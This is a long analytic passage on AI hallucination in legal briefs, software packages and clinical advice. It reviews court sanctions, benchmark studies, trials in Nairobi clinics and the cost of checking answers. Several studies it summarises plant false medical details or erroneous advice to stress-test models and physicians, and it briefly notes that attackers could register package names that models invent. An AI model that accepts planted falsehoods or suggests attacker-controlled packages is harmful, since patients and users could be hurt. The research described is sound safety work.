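| False quotation | A sentence credited to *Kamalthas v. INS* that is not in that decision | Search the text of the decision |
| Real case misdescribed | *Singh v. Gonzales*, cited for a rule about translation errors and a witness's credibility, which it does not discuss | Read the decision |

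Looking up a case shows only whether it exists, and even that requires checking the name as well as the number. A citation such as "28 F.4th 742" means page 742 of volume 28 of a series of court reports, and that page may well fall within a different decision. Similarly, a PMID that a model guesses may belong to a different paper.

Checking a quotation requires searching the decision it is credited to. The sentence credited to *Kamalthas* appears in a different case, so a lawyer who searched the whole database and saw a result might wrongly conclude that the sentence came from *Kamalthas*.

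Looking up a case and searching it for keywords does not show whether it supports a claim. The lawyers in *LNU* had cited an invented case, "Eduardo v. Garland", for the claim that reports on conditions in a country can support an asylum seeker's fear of persecution. When they asked to correct their brief, they replaced that case with a real one, *Udo v. Garland*, which does not support the claim. A keyword search would find such reports mentioned in *Udo*, but the opinion mentions them only to distinguish an earlier case in which they had little value as evidence.

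Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware fee dispute, that attributed invented quotations to real decisions. After the other side complained, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The court fined him $2,500 but spared the firm because it had a policy on checking AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a court publicly reprimanded a former government lawyer for an AI-drafted brief with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings.

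Two of the 50 January entries in Charlotin's database involve decisions that a later court had overturned. Such a decision is no longer good law, even if a model quotes and describes it accurately. A lawyer can miss this even when reading the decision carefully, and has to look for later decisions that affect it.

### What the duty to check requires

The Ninth Circuit judges held that lawyers break the rules by signing and filing a brief with false citations, whether AI or a person invented them. They did not object to the use of AI. A lawyer must read every authority in a filing, not just confirm that the cases exist and are roughly on the right subject.

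They thought misdescribed cases could be more dangerous to the profession than invented ones, because lawyers and judges are less likely to notice them. The opposing side may not point out false citations either. In *LNU*, the government's lawyers did not mention the invented cases in their reply.

Toohey, in *Orange County immigration attorneys suspended for filing briefs filled with AI-hallucinated errors*, reports that the court fined the two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from the court for six months. The judges said the penalties were severe because, after the filing, one lawyer called the invented cases typographical errors and the other repeatedly denied at the hearing that anyone had used AI. They wrote that a prompt admission might have led to a lighter penalty.

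The asylum seekers in *LNU* won their petition and the plaintiffs in *Leiske* won their fee dispute, but the lawyers still received penalties. These outcomes suggest that false citations do not always change who wins, and that the harm may lie more in the time judges and opponents spend looking for cases that do not exist.

One trial court was more forgiving when the error came from an established publisher. In *Gharavi v. Google*, another of the January entries, a lawyer cited a nonexistent case that had come from Bloomberg Law. The court found that the lawyer had been neither reckless nor dishonest and refused to impose sanctions. It would be unwise to rely on this single decision after *LNU*.

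### Commercial legal research tools

Legal publishers sell AI tools that retrieve decisions from their own databases before answering. In 2023 LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said that retrieval avoided hallucinations. Magesh and Surani (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, later published in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose the questions or the scoring to suit the results.

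The researchers put legal queries to Lexis+ AI, to two Thomson Reuters products and to GPT-4. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong about the law or the facts, or if the source it cited did not support it. The publishers' tools each hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time, which was less often than GPT-4 but far more often than their advertising suggested.

Much of the disagreement is about how to define hallucination. According to the Ninth Circuit, popular legal tools seem to have counted only invented material as hallucination. Under that definition, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 school segregation case, would never hallucinate. Magesh and Surani use this example to show that the narrow definition is irrational, and the Ninth Circuit agreed and adopted their broader one. The publishers' promise about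 citations could therefore be literally true while a large share of the answers misled the user.

The newer tools most often erred by misreading real decisions. They misstated what a court had decided, confused one legal actor with another, or failed to account for which courts' decisions bind which others. Retrieval could lead a tool to confuse legal actors because a judge usually sets out each side's argument before deciding between them, so a decision can clearly state a rule that the judge goes on to reject. If the software retrieves only that passage, the model may present the losing argument as the law. An automatic checker that compares the claim with the same passage would then approve it.

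These queries date from 2024, and the tools have changed since. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit judges wrote that they knew of no more recent independent figures, and accepted that the rates might have fallen. Charlotin's falling quarterly counts are consistent with lower rates, but they mostly cover invented cases, which retrieval is best at preventing.

General models with web search still had trouble with law in early 2026. About a third of Claude Opus 4.5's cited legal claims failed Fan and colleagues' checks. That rate can't be compared with the publishers' rates because it counts claims instead of answers. A publisher's tool also has the full text of the decisions, which an open web search may not find.

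### Software and invented packages

Programmers build software largely from *packages*, collections of ready-made code that other people have published. Public registries list packages by name, and the best-known are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model that writes a program also names the packages the program needs, and it can invent a package name just as it can invent a court case.

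Installing an invented package usually fails immediately, because the registry has no package by that name. However, anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker could publish harmful code under a name that models tend to invent.

Automatic checks of package names also raise some false alarms, because a checker that only compared names with a public registry would count some real packages as invented. A package's name in the code can differ from its name in the registry. For example, Python programmers install "opencv-python" but import it as "cv2". A company's private packages do not appear in a public registry.

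Like a legal case, a package can exist without supporting what the model claims about it. But programmers, unlike lawyers, can check by running the code. If the code calls a function that the package does not contain, the program stops with an error message showing which line failed. Many AI coding tools now run the code they write and correct such errors before a person sees them.

Running the code also exposes outdated information. Until 2023 the Python data library pandas had a function called "append" for adding rows to a table, and many older tutorials still recommend it. A program that uses it fails with a current version of pandas. The text of a court decision stays the same after the decision is overturned, so reading it doesn't reveal that it is outdated.

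A program can also run without complaint and give the wrong answer. Suppose the pharmacist's hospital wants a small program to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, and a model writes one using a standard formula:

clearance = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

The formula gives a result in millilitres per minute when weight is in kilograms and creatinine, a waste product in the blood, is in milligrams per decilitre. For women, the formula multiplies the result by 0.85, a step the model leaves out.

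For an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kilograms and has a creatinine level of 1.5, the program gives 33, but the correct figure is 28. If the dosing table calls for a lower dose when the figure is below 30, she will get too much of the drug. The program contains no invented packages or functions, so it would have passed Fan and colleagues' test for programming, and it runs without an error.

Some silent errors are easier to spot than the figure of 33, which looks ordinary. If the hospital's laboratory reports creatinine in micromoles per litre and the program does not convert it, the program's result for the same patient is below 1, which a pharmacist would recognise as implausible.

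Running a program also tests only the parts that run. In Python, a call to a nonexistent function causes no error until the program reaches that line. If the line runs only for patients with no recorded weight, the program could work for months before it fails. Languages such as Java and Rust check most names before the program starts, so they catch this error earlier, but they would not catch the missing 0.85 either.

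Programmers look for silent errors by writing tests, which run the program on examples with known answers. A test for this program might check that the result for the 80-year-old woman is 28. If the same model writes both the program and the test, it may leave out the same step from both, and the test will pass with an answer of 33. The expected answer has to come from another source, such as a worked example in a pharmacology reference.

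## Medicine, where advice can do harm before it is checked

A programmer can test a program before anyone relies on it, but a clinician may act on a recommendation within minutes, and the patient's reaction may be the first sign that it was wrong.

### What goes wrong in clinical answers

Some of the best evidence from routine care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, see most of the patients. In 2024 the officers could press a button in a patient's electronic record to get feedback on the case from GPT-4o. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 of these responses. The physicians found hallucinations, defined in the study as fabricated or clinically inaccurate information,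 in 50 (3.4 percent).

In 14 of the 50 responses, the model misidentified a drug or misread an abbreviation. For example, it expanded "FGC", the clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". In eight, it contradicted the notes, for instance by stating that a patient had no signs of dehydration when the notes didn't mention hydration. In another eight, it misjudged a measurement. For example, it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95 percent as abnormal, although that level can be normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

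The reviewers also judged 115 responses (7.8 percent) potentially harmful. Only 50 responses contained a hallucination, so at least 65 of the potentially harmful ones did not. The most common fault was an unsuitable medicine, in 54 cases, followed by failure to mention a critical possible diagnosis, in 37. Six responses gave a wrong or unsafe dose. A hallucination rate therefore does not measure much of the danger, because advice can also harm a patient through what it leaves out. But the clinicians' own notes were hardly a safe alternative, since the reviewers had safety concerns about 37 percent of them before the model gave any feedback.

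A model can also give a wrong dose by taking a real one from another field of medicine. *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology* reports that the model repeatedly recommended 4 milligrams of zoledronic acid, a drug that protects bone, every six months for three years. Doctors use that schedule for osteoporosis, but cancer patients typically receive the drug every 3 to 12 weeks. Three of the four experts marked the advice as incorrect and one called it a hallucination. A pharmacist who searched for the schedule would find it in genuine documents and would have to notice that they were about osteoporosis patients.

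Errors also differ in what they would lead a clinician to do. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) point out that the usual hallucination rates give an invented citation the same weight as an invented treatment protocol. They audited five models' answers about orthodontics and sorted the errors into clinical, operational and epistemic tiers.

### False details in the question

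In the Penda review, the false information came from the model, but it can also come from the question, and the model may then build on it. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (2025), Omar, Sorin and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented laboratory test, physical sign or disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives the examples of a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign". Physicians checked the cases, and the researchers gave them to six models and counted a response as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail.

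Across models and settings, the rate ranged from 50 to 82 percent. Adding a cautionary instruction to the prompt lowered the average rate from 66 to 44 percent, and GPT-4o's rate from 53 to 23 percent. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, made no significant difference. This makes sense if the errors came from the question rather than from random word choice.

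A difference in method may explain why these results look inconsistent with those of Fan and colleagues, who found that models abstained more often about invented things than about obscure real ones. Fan and colleagues asked directly about the invented item, while Omar and colleagues hid it in an otherwise ordinary case. A model that would decline to define serum neurostatin may still accept it as one of several test results.

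*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review of such experiments, classes this one as unlike real use because the researchers deliberately misrepresented the facts. The objection is reasonable, since few doctors will order a test that does not exist, but people often ask questions that contain honest mistakes. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) used 1,273 examination cases to simulate patients who brought biased beliefs to a consultation. All six models became markedly less accurate with these patients, whereas an ordinary conversation changed their accuracy by at most six percentage points.

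The models Omar and colleagues tested are now old. *Clinical AI Hallucination*, a page by the software vendor Respan, reports that in a 2026 follow-up GPT-5 accepted the false detail 65 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for GPT-4o. If that is right, a more capable model is not necessarily better at rejecting false information it is given. Stronger models have come out since GPT-5 and may do better.

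### Traps in conversations and case reports

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, built a larger test of the same weakness, with 4,695 cases. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to plant false or misleading material in realistic medical conversations, or to write misleading questions about published case reports. In one conversation, a user describes severe chest pain and sweating. The original reply advised calling the emergency services. In the altered version, the assistant blames stress or fatigue and suggests resting at home, and the user then asks how best to rest. A safe reply has to contradict the assistant's earlier advice. One of the case-report questions is about a tumour's "CRHI", an index that does not exist.

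Each case had about four marking criteria. Sixty physicians checked these criteria and the traps, and DeepSeek-R1 then judged the replies. The published hallucination rate is the share of criteria that a model failed.

| Criteria failed (%) | Conversations | Case reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.5 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4 | 36.0 |
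| Qwen3 | 51.3 | 62.4 |

Llama 4 Scout did worst in the conversations, failing 79.3 percent of the criteria. In these conversations, the models often treated invented drugs, diseases, tests, guidelines and papers as real. Fake guidelines are a particular problem for the pharmacist, who might half-remember a guideline's name, include it in the question, and receive a dose that the model attributes to it.

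A reply can fail a criterion without stating anything false. One criterion for the CRHI question requires the reply to discuss kidney function, so a model that correctly rejected the index but left out the kidneys would fail one criterion in three and receive a hallucination rate of 33 percent. The ranking may not be entirely fair, because Gemini wrote the traps and then came first on the case reports, and DeepSeek judged its own answers. Since all these models date from 2025 and the test was designed to mislead them, the rates are a poor guide to how often a current model errs on an ordinary question.

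### Medical chatbots in a public store

Patients can also consult customised versions of ChatGPT, which anyone can publish in OpenAI's store. In January 2026, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood found 6,233 medical ones there (*Do No Harm?*, 2026). They tested the 1,000 most used, the 250 least used and a random 250 from the middle. They asked each chatbot five times about a single scenario from MedQA, a set of medical examination questions. A language model scored the answers for factual accuracy from 0 to 1.

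The average score was 0.92, but between 25 and 30 percent of the chatbots scored below 0.8. Among the 1,000 most used, accuracy barely correlated with the number of conversations or with users' reviews. A single question is a weak measure of a chatbot's medical knowledge, so noise in the scores may partly explain this. Even so, users have little other information for choosing a chatbot. More than 90 percent of the chatbots had no ratings, and one developer had published 690 of them.

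### Physicians who receive wrong advice

Physicians can catch errors in AI advice that patients would miss, and good advice can help physicians correct their own errors. The first results were disappointing. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a more encouraging 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI advice improved diagnosis whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but the physicians working with it still did not clearly beat the AI alone.

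*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) measured it in 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that included training in evaluating AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly selected half of the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

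The physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The flawed recommendations contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by an average of about 28 points in the affected cases. The physicians could ignore the chatbot, but about 70 percent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

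The trial shows that bad advice does harm, but not that physicians would do better without AI, because both groups had it. An adviser that made a serious error in half of its cases would also be unusually bad. If a model is nearly always right, however, users may stop checking it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent.

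Warnings can reduce the harm from wrong advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians with AI training received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with serious errors planted in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating averaged the verdicts of three models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

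A hospital could give the pharmacist a similar rating without knowing where the model's answer came from. The rating would help less with an error all the models share, such as an outdated dose that appears throughout their training data. Other models may also find it easier to spot an error researchers planted than one a model made.

### Citations that seem to support the advice

Citations should help physicians decide when to trust a model, if the physicians can tell whether the cited sources support the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports before answering. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions unaided. They then saw CORA's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer,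 and could change their own answers.

Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The table covers the decisions on which CORA could have made a difference because only the physician or only CORA was initially right.

| Situation | Desired response | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
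|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong | Adopt CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians gave up the right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support a wrong one, but almost always kept their own answer when no source did. Relying on the sources was still sensible overall. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9 percent of the time when most of them thought at least one source supported its answer, and 65.8 percent of the time otherwise.

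The study used only 15 cases. The researchers did not assign support at random, so physicians may have been more likely to see support in a source when they already found the answer persuasive. Because no group saw CORA's answers without citations, the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the sources. It does show that reading a citation does not rule out a wrong answer. This matters because earlier tests found that models often cite real articles that do not support their claims.

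CORA also had difficulty finding suitable sources. It classified the evidence as sufficient within three rounds of searching for only 45.5 percent of the full set of 4,855 examination questions. Retrieval helped most where the models could not have memorised the answer. Gemma 3, the weakest of the five models tested, improved from 37.5 to 60.2 percent with CORA on case reports published after its training ended. GPT-5 improved only from 77.1 to 80.5 percent.

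### Trials in working clinics

Written cases leave out most of what happens in a clinic, including the clinician's freedom to ignore the computer's advice. In January 2025 Penda replaced its button with a system that runs automatically as the clinician fills in the record. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern that the clinician can choose to read, and red for a safety-critical issue that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

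*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without this system over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed records and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI, or one fewer diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for about every 14. The clinicians also seemed to learn from the system, since the share of their visits that first triggered a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent during the study.

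These are large benefits for a system that used GPT-4o, now an old model. However, several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the model. Fewer errors in the records also did not clearly lead to better health. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

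*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the system and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription.

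Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Kawangware, for example, had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other. After adjustment for clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2 percent to 1 percent, so a benefit that large is unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a smaller one.

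An expert panel rated the notes in the AI group as more complete, with better diagnoses and treatment plans. This probably partly reflects better care, but clinicians could also copy the model's suggestions into the record, which would improve the notes whether or not the suggestions changed how they treated patients.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It considered 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' decision was justified in only 284 cases. Because so few alerts were bad, most of the unjustified decisions must have been failures to follow good advice.

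Penda's clinicians, who sometimes ignored the model when it was right, also sometimes followed it when it was wrong, as automation bias would lead them to do. Agweyu and colleagues' review of the 2024 version found that 67 of the 115 potentially harmful recommendations appeared at least partly in the final notes, although in 62 percent of all cases the clinicians had changed nothing in response to the model. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm as a result.

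*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that patients used before seeing a specialist. A statistical classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's assessment from the notes of doctors who did not, so the doctors who had it probably did not copy it wholesale. This test would not detect cases where a doctor occasionally accepted a wrong suggestion.

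### The US rule on reviewing the basis for advice

In the United States, whether a clinician can check a recommendation affects how the law treats the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software for diagnosis and treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

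1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic equipment.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

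Software that fails any of these can still be legal, but the FDA may regulate it as a device. The agency's current interpretation is in its nonbinding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, dated January 29, 2026, which replaced a version issued 23 days earlier.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the intended patients and the data it needs, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. It should also explain in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. An analysis in National Law Review adds that the software should show relevant information about the patient and what is known and unknown. The FDA also considers how automated the software is and how quickly the professional has to decide, according to another analysis in National Law Review. A doctor treating a cardiac arrest, for example,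 has no time to review the basis for a recommendation.

The developer of a language model that recommends doses in kidney failure might, for example, state that it is for adult hospital patients and requires their age, weight and creatinine level. The developer would also describe how the system finds and uses dosing tables, and report how often it was right in tests. For the pharmacist's patient, the system would show the values it used, a warning that the last creatinine result was three days old, and the row of the manufacturer's table that gives the dose.

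The pharmacist can check the dose against the retrieved table, so the developer does not need to trace it to the model's training documents. A plain-language account of how a developer trained a neural network would not by itself help the pharmacist check a dose. A model that answers from its weights alone, without a source document, would have more difficulty giving a professional something to review.

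The criterion concerns what the software enables a professional to do, but it does not ensure that the professional does it well. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues could see the sources and had to assess each one, yet they abandoned 15 correct answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. *AI Consilium* also cites work by Jabbour and colleagues, who found that biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

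### Prescribing from a short list in Utah

Utah is trying another way to control the risk in a state-approved pilot that began on October 5, 2026. The pilot lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review describes the rules in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. The company says the pilot is the first of its kind in the country, although Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications.

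These controls work even if no one knows which documents led the AI to a particular choice. The list prevents the AI from prescribing an invented drug, and experts can check the evidence for each treatment once instead of every time the AI recommends it. The AI could still choose the wrong treatment or mistake another skin condition for acne, but a mistake with a cream is usually less dangerous than one with a drug that acts on the whole body.

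The staged reviews also measure how often the AI is wrong, though only roughly at first. If 3 percent of its prescriptions contained a serious error, the chance of seeing none in the first 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A first 100 without a serious error is therefore compatible with an error rate of nearly 3 percent. After 500 patients without one, the upper limit falls to about 0.6 percent. These figures assume that the physicians notice every error, which becomes less certain if a long run of sound prescriptions leads them to expect the next one to be sound.

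Acne suits this approach because it is common and the treatments on the list are fairly mild. The pharmacist's hospital might take years to treat 100 patients with kidney failure who need the same rare drug, and an error in any one case could be serious. The hospital cannot wait for a track record, so the pharmacist has to check the dose before the patient receives it.

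## Whether a reliable answer needs a source

Checking every dose takes time, which may seem wasted if the model is nearly always right. The case for checking anyway rests on an argument about justification:

1. A professional should act on a recommendation only if they can justify acting on it.
2. Justifying it requires a basis that the professional, or someone reviewing their work, can inspect.
3. A model that answers from its weights provides no such basis.
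4. A professional should therefore not act on such an answer alone.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the pharmacist may still use the model's answer to decide where to look. The argument also doesn't apply to a system that retrieves the manufacturer's dosing table and displays the relevant row.

### What counts as a basis

A doctor whose patient is deteriorating may be justified in acting on a recommendation without knowing that it is right, because waiting is more dangerous. Some claims need no support. Wührl and colleagues point out that a common fact such as "grass is green" needs no attribution, whereas newsworthy claims clearly do. Among pharmacists, the fact that the kidneys clear many drugs is common knowledge, but the adjusted dose of a rarely used drug is not.

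The argument depends most on what counts as a basis. If only a document counted, the second premise would be false, because professionals rely on many results that come without one. The pharmacist's creatinine figure, for example, comes from a laboratory analyser without any explanation. Laboratory staff trust the analyser because they regularly test it on samples whose creatinine level they already know. A basis can therefore be a document, an argument that someone can follow, or a record of tests.

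### Answers that carry their own evidence

A computer-checked proof needs no outside source because anyone can inspect it. OpenAI's model supplied such a proof about Yang–Mills theory, so it is a counterexample to the third premise.

Most professional advice is only partly like this. Suppose the model's explanation is that the kidneys normally clear 80 percent of the drug and this patient's kidneys work at a quarter of the normal rate. The body would clear the drug at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 of the usual rate, so the patient needs about 40 percent of the usual dose. The pharmacist can check the arithmetic and judge whether the method suits the drug. But the 80 percent came from the model's weights, and if the true figure were 50 percent, the same calculation would give about 63 percent of the usual dose.

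The explanation has still helped, because the pharmacist now only has to look up one number that pharmacology references list for many drugs, instead of a dosing recommendation for this exact situation. It doesn't matter whether the model reached its answer this way. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* makes the related argument that even an approximate account of a system's reasoning can help clinicians justify decisions they make with it. That is convincing when the clinician can test the explanation independently, as with the dose calculation, but an explanation that only sounds reasonable could make a wrong dose more persuasive.

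### A good record in place of an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy should matter more than explanation in medical AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and nobody is yet certain why lithium stabilises mood. Explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. By London's argument, insisting on a system that people can explain when an unexplainable one is more accurate will harm some patients.

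This is a strong argument against requiring doctors to know how a treatment or a system works, but a weaker one against requiring evidence. A doctor who prescribes lithium can't explain its effect but can point to trials showing that it has one. London wants the same kind of careful testing for AI, and other people can inspect the results. His argument therefore allows the evidence to be about the system as a whole rather than each answer. A review of the wider debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reaches a similarly mixed conclusion. It finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

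The pharmacist may learn little about a rare case from a model's average accuracy. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 dosing questions, including 20 about rarely used drugs, and it answers 980 correctly. If 10 of its 20 errors were on the rare-drug questions, it would be 98 percent accurate overall but only 50 percent accurate on the kind of question the pharmacist is asking.

The hospital could test rare drugs separately, but 20 questions are too few. Even if the model answered them all correctly, its true error rate could be nearly 14 percent, by the same calculation as for the Utah pilot. If fifty hospitals each contributed 20 such questions, they could lower that limit to about 0.3 percent. A shared test would largely meet the objection, although the hospitals would have to repeat it whenever the developer changed the model.

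A record of accuracy also applies only to the task that was tested. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. The patients with asthma were less likely to die because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model's accuracy to decide who could safely go home would have put these patients in danger.

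### Experts who have forgotten their sources

People also forget where they learned things, and we don't usually consider their knowledge worthless as a result. Philosophers call this the problem of *forgotten evidence*. In an example by Alvin Goldman, a woman reads about the health benefits of broccoli in a newspaper's science section. A year later she still believes broccoli is healthy but can't remember why. Her belief still seems justified. If so, it is unfair to dismiss a model's answer merely because the model can't name the documents it learned from.

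Goldman also considered a version in which the woman had read the claim in an unreliable tabloid. Her present state of mind is the same, but her belief no longer seems justified. The quality of the original source can therefore matter even when she has no way to check it. Similarly, a model's answer about a rare drug might come from a sound guideline, outdated lecture notes or a guess based on other drugs, and it may read the same in each case.

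An unsourced answer is easier to assess when it comes from a human expert. A pharmacist's degree, examinations and supervised practice make it likely that most of what they half-remember came from a good source. Models pass professional examinations too, but their knowledge is more uneven, and rephrasing a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

A pharmacist can also ask a colleague, "Are you sure?" The colleague may reply that they haven't used the drug for years and that the pharmacist should look it up. They have a reason to be frank, because they could lose their reputation or their licence over a careless answer. The pharmacist can ask a model the same question, and sometimes it will withdraw a mistake. But the SimpleQA tests showed that a model can remain badly overconfident even after a warning. People are often overconfident too, so the difference between them and models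 is one of degree.

The comparison with human memory is fair for routine matters. But a hospital would expect a pharmacist to look up the dose of a rare drug for a patient with kidney failure, even if the pharmacist felt sure they remembered it. Requiring a source for the model's answer applies the same standard.

### What a check is worth

Looking everything up would be wasteful, so a professional needs some way to decide when to do it. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *H* the harm if nobody catches the error, *d* the chance that a check catches it, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is pH. With one, it is c + p(1 − d)H, because the professional pays for the check and some errors still get through. Checking is worthwhile when

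p × H × d > c

This assumes that a caught error does no harm and that checking never leads anyone to reject a right answer. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the decision varies between fields.

| | Package name | Court decision | Drug dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of error (p) | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Average harm of an uncaught error (H) | $25 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Chance that a check catches it (d) | 90% | 95% | 90% |
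| Expected saving from a check | $0.23 | $475 | $900 |
| Cost of a check (c) | $1 | $100 | $20 |
| Error rate at which checking breaks even | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.04% |

An invented package name usually wastes a few minutes of a programmer's time, worth say $5. If one invented name in 1,000 belongs to an attacker and leads to $20,000 of damage, the expected loss per invented name rises by $20. Spending a minute checking each name by hand isn't worthwhile at these prices, but an automatic check that costs a fraction of a cent is. The check has to cover who published the package and when, because an attacker's package exists and would pass a simple lookup.

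The $100 for the court decision pays a lawyer to read it for about 20 minutes. The $10,000 harm covers a fine, lost time and some damage to the lawyer's reputation. It could be much higher. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) mentions a sanctions order of more than $110,000. A one-minute search for the case name would cost about $5 and save $150 on average, even if it caught just 30 percent of errors. Reading the decision is still worth the additional cost.

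We assume that one wrong dose in 20 causes an injury, and we value each injury at $1 million. Checking is then worth its cost unless the model makes fewer than one error in about 2,250 doses. A hospital would need about 6,700 error-free tests in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that a model was that reliable. This makes the reply to London more precise. A model's track record could in principle replace the check, but it has to be extraordinarily good when the harm is large and the check is cheap.

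Delay can reverse the result. If waiting 15 minutes to check exposed the patient to an expected harm of $2,000, that harm would exceed the $900 saved by checking.

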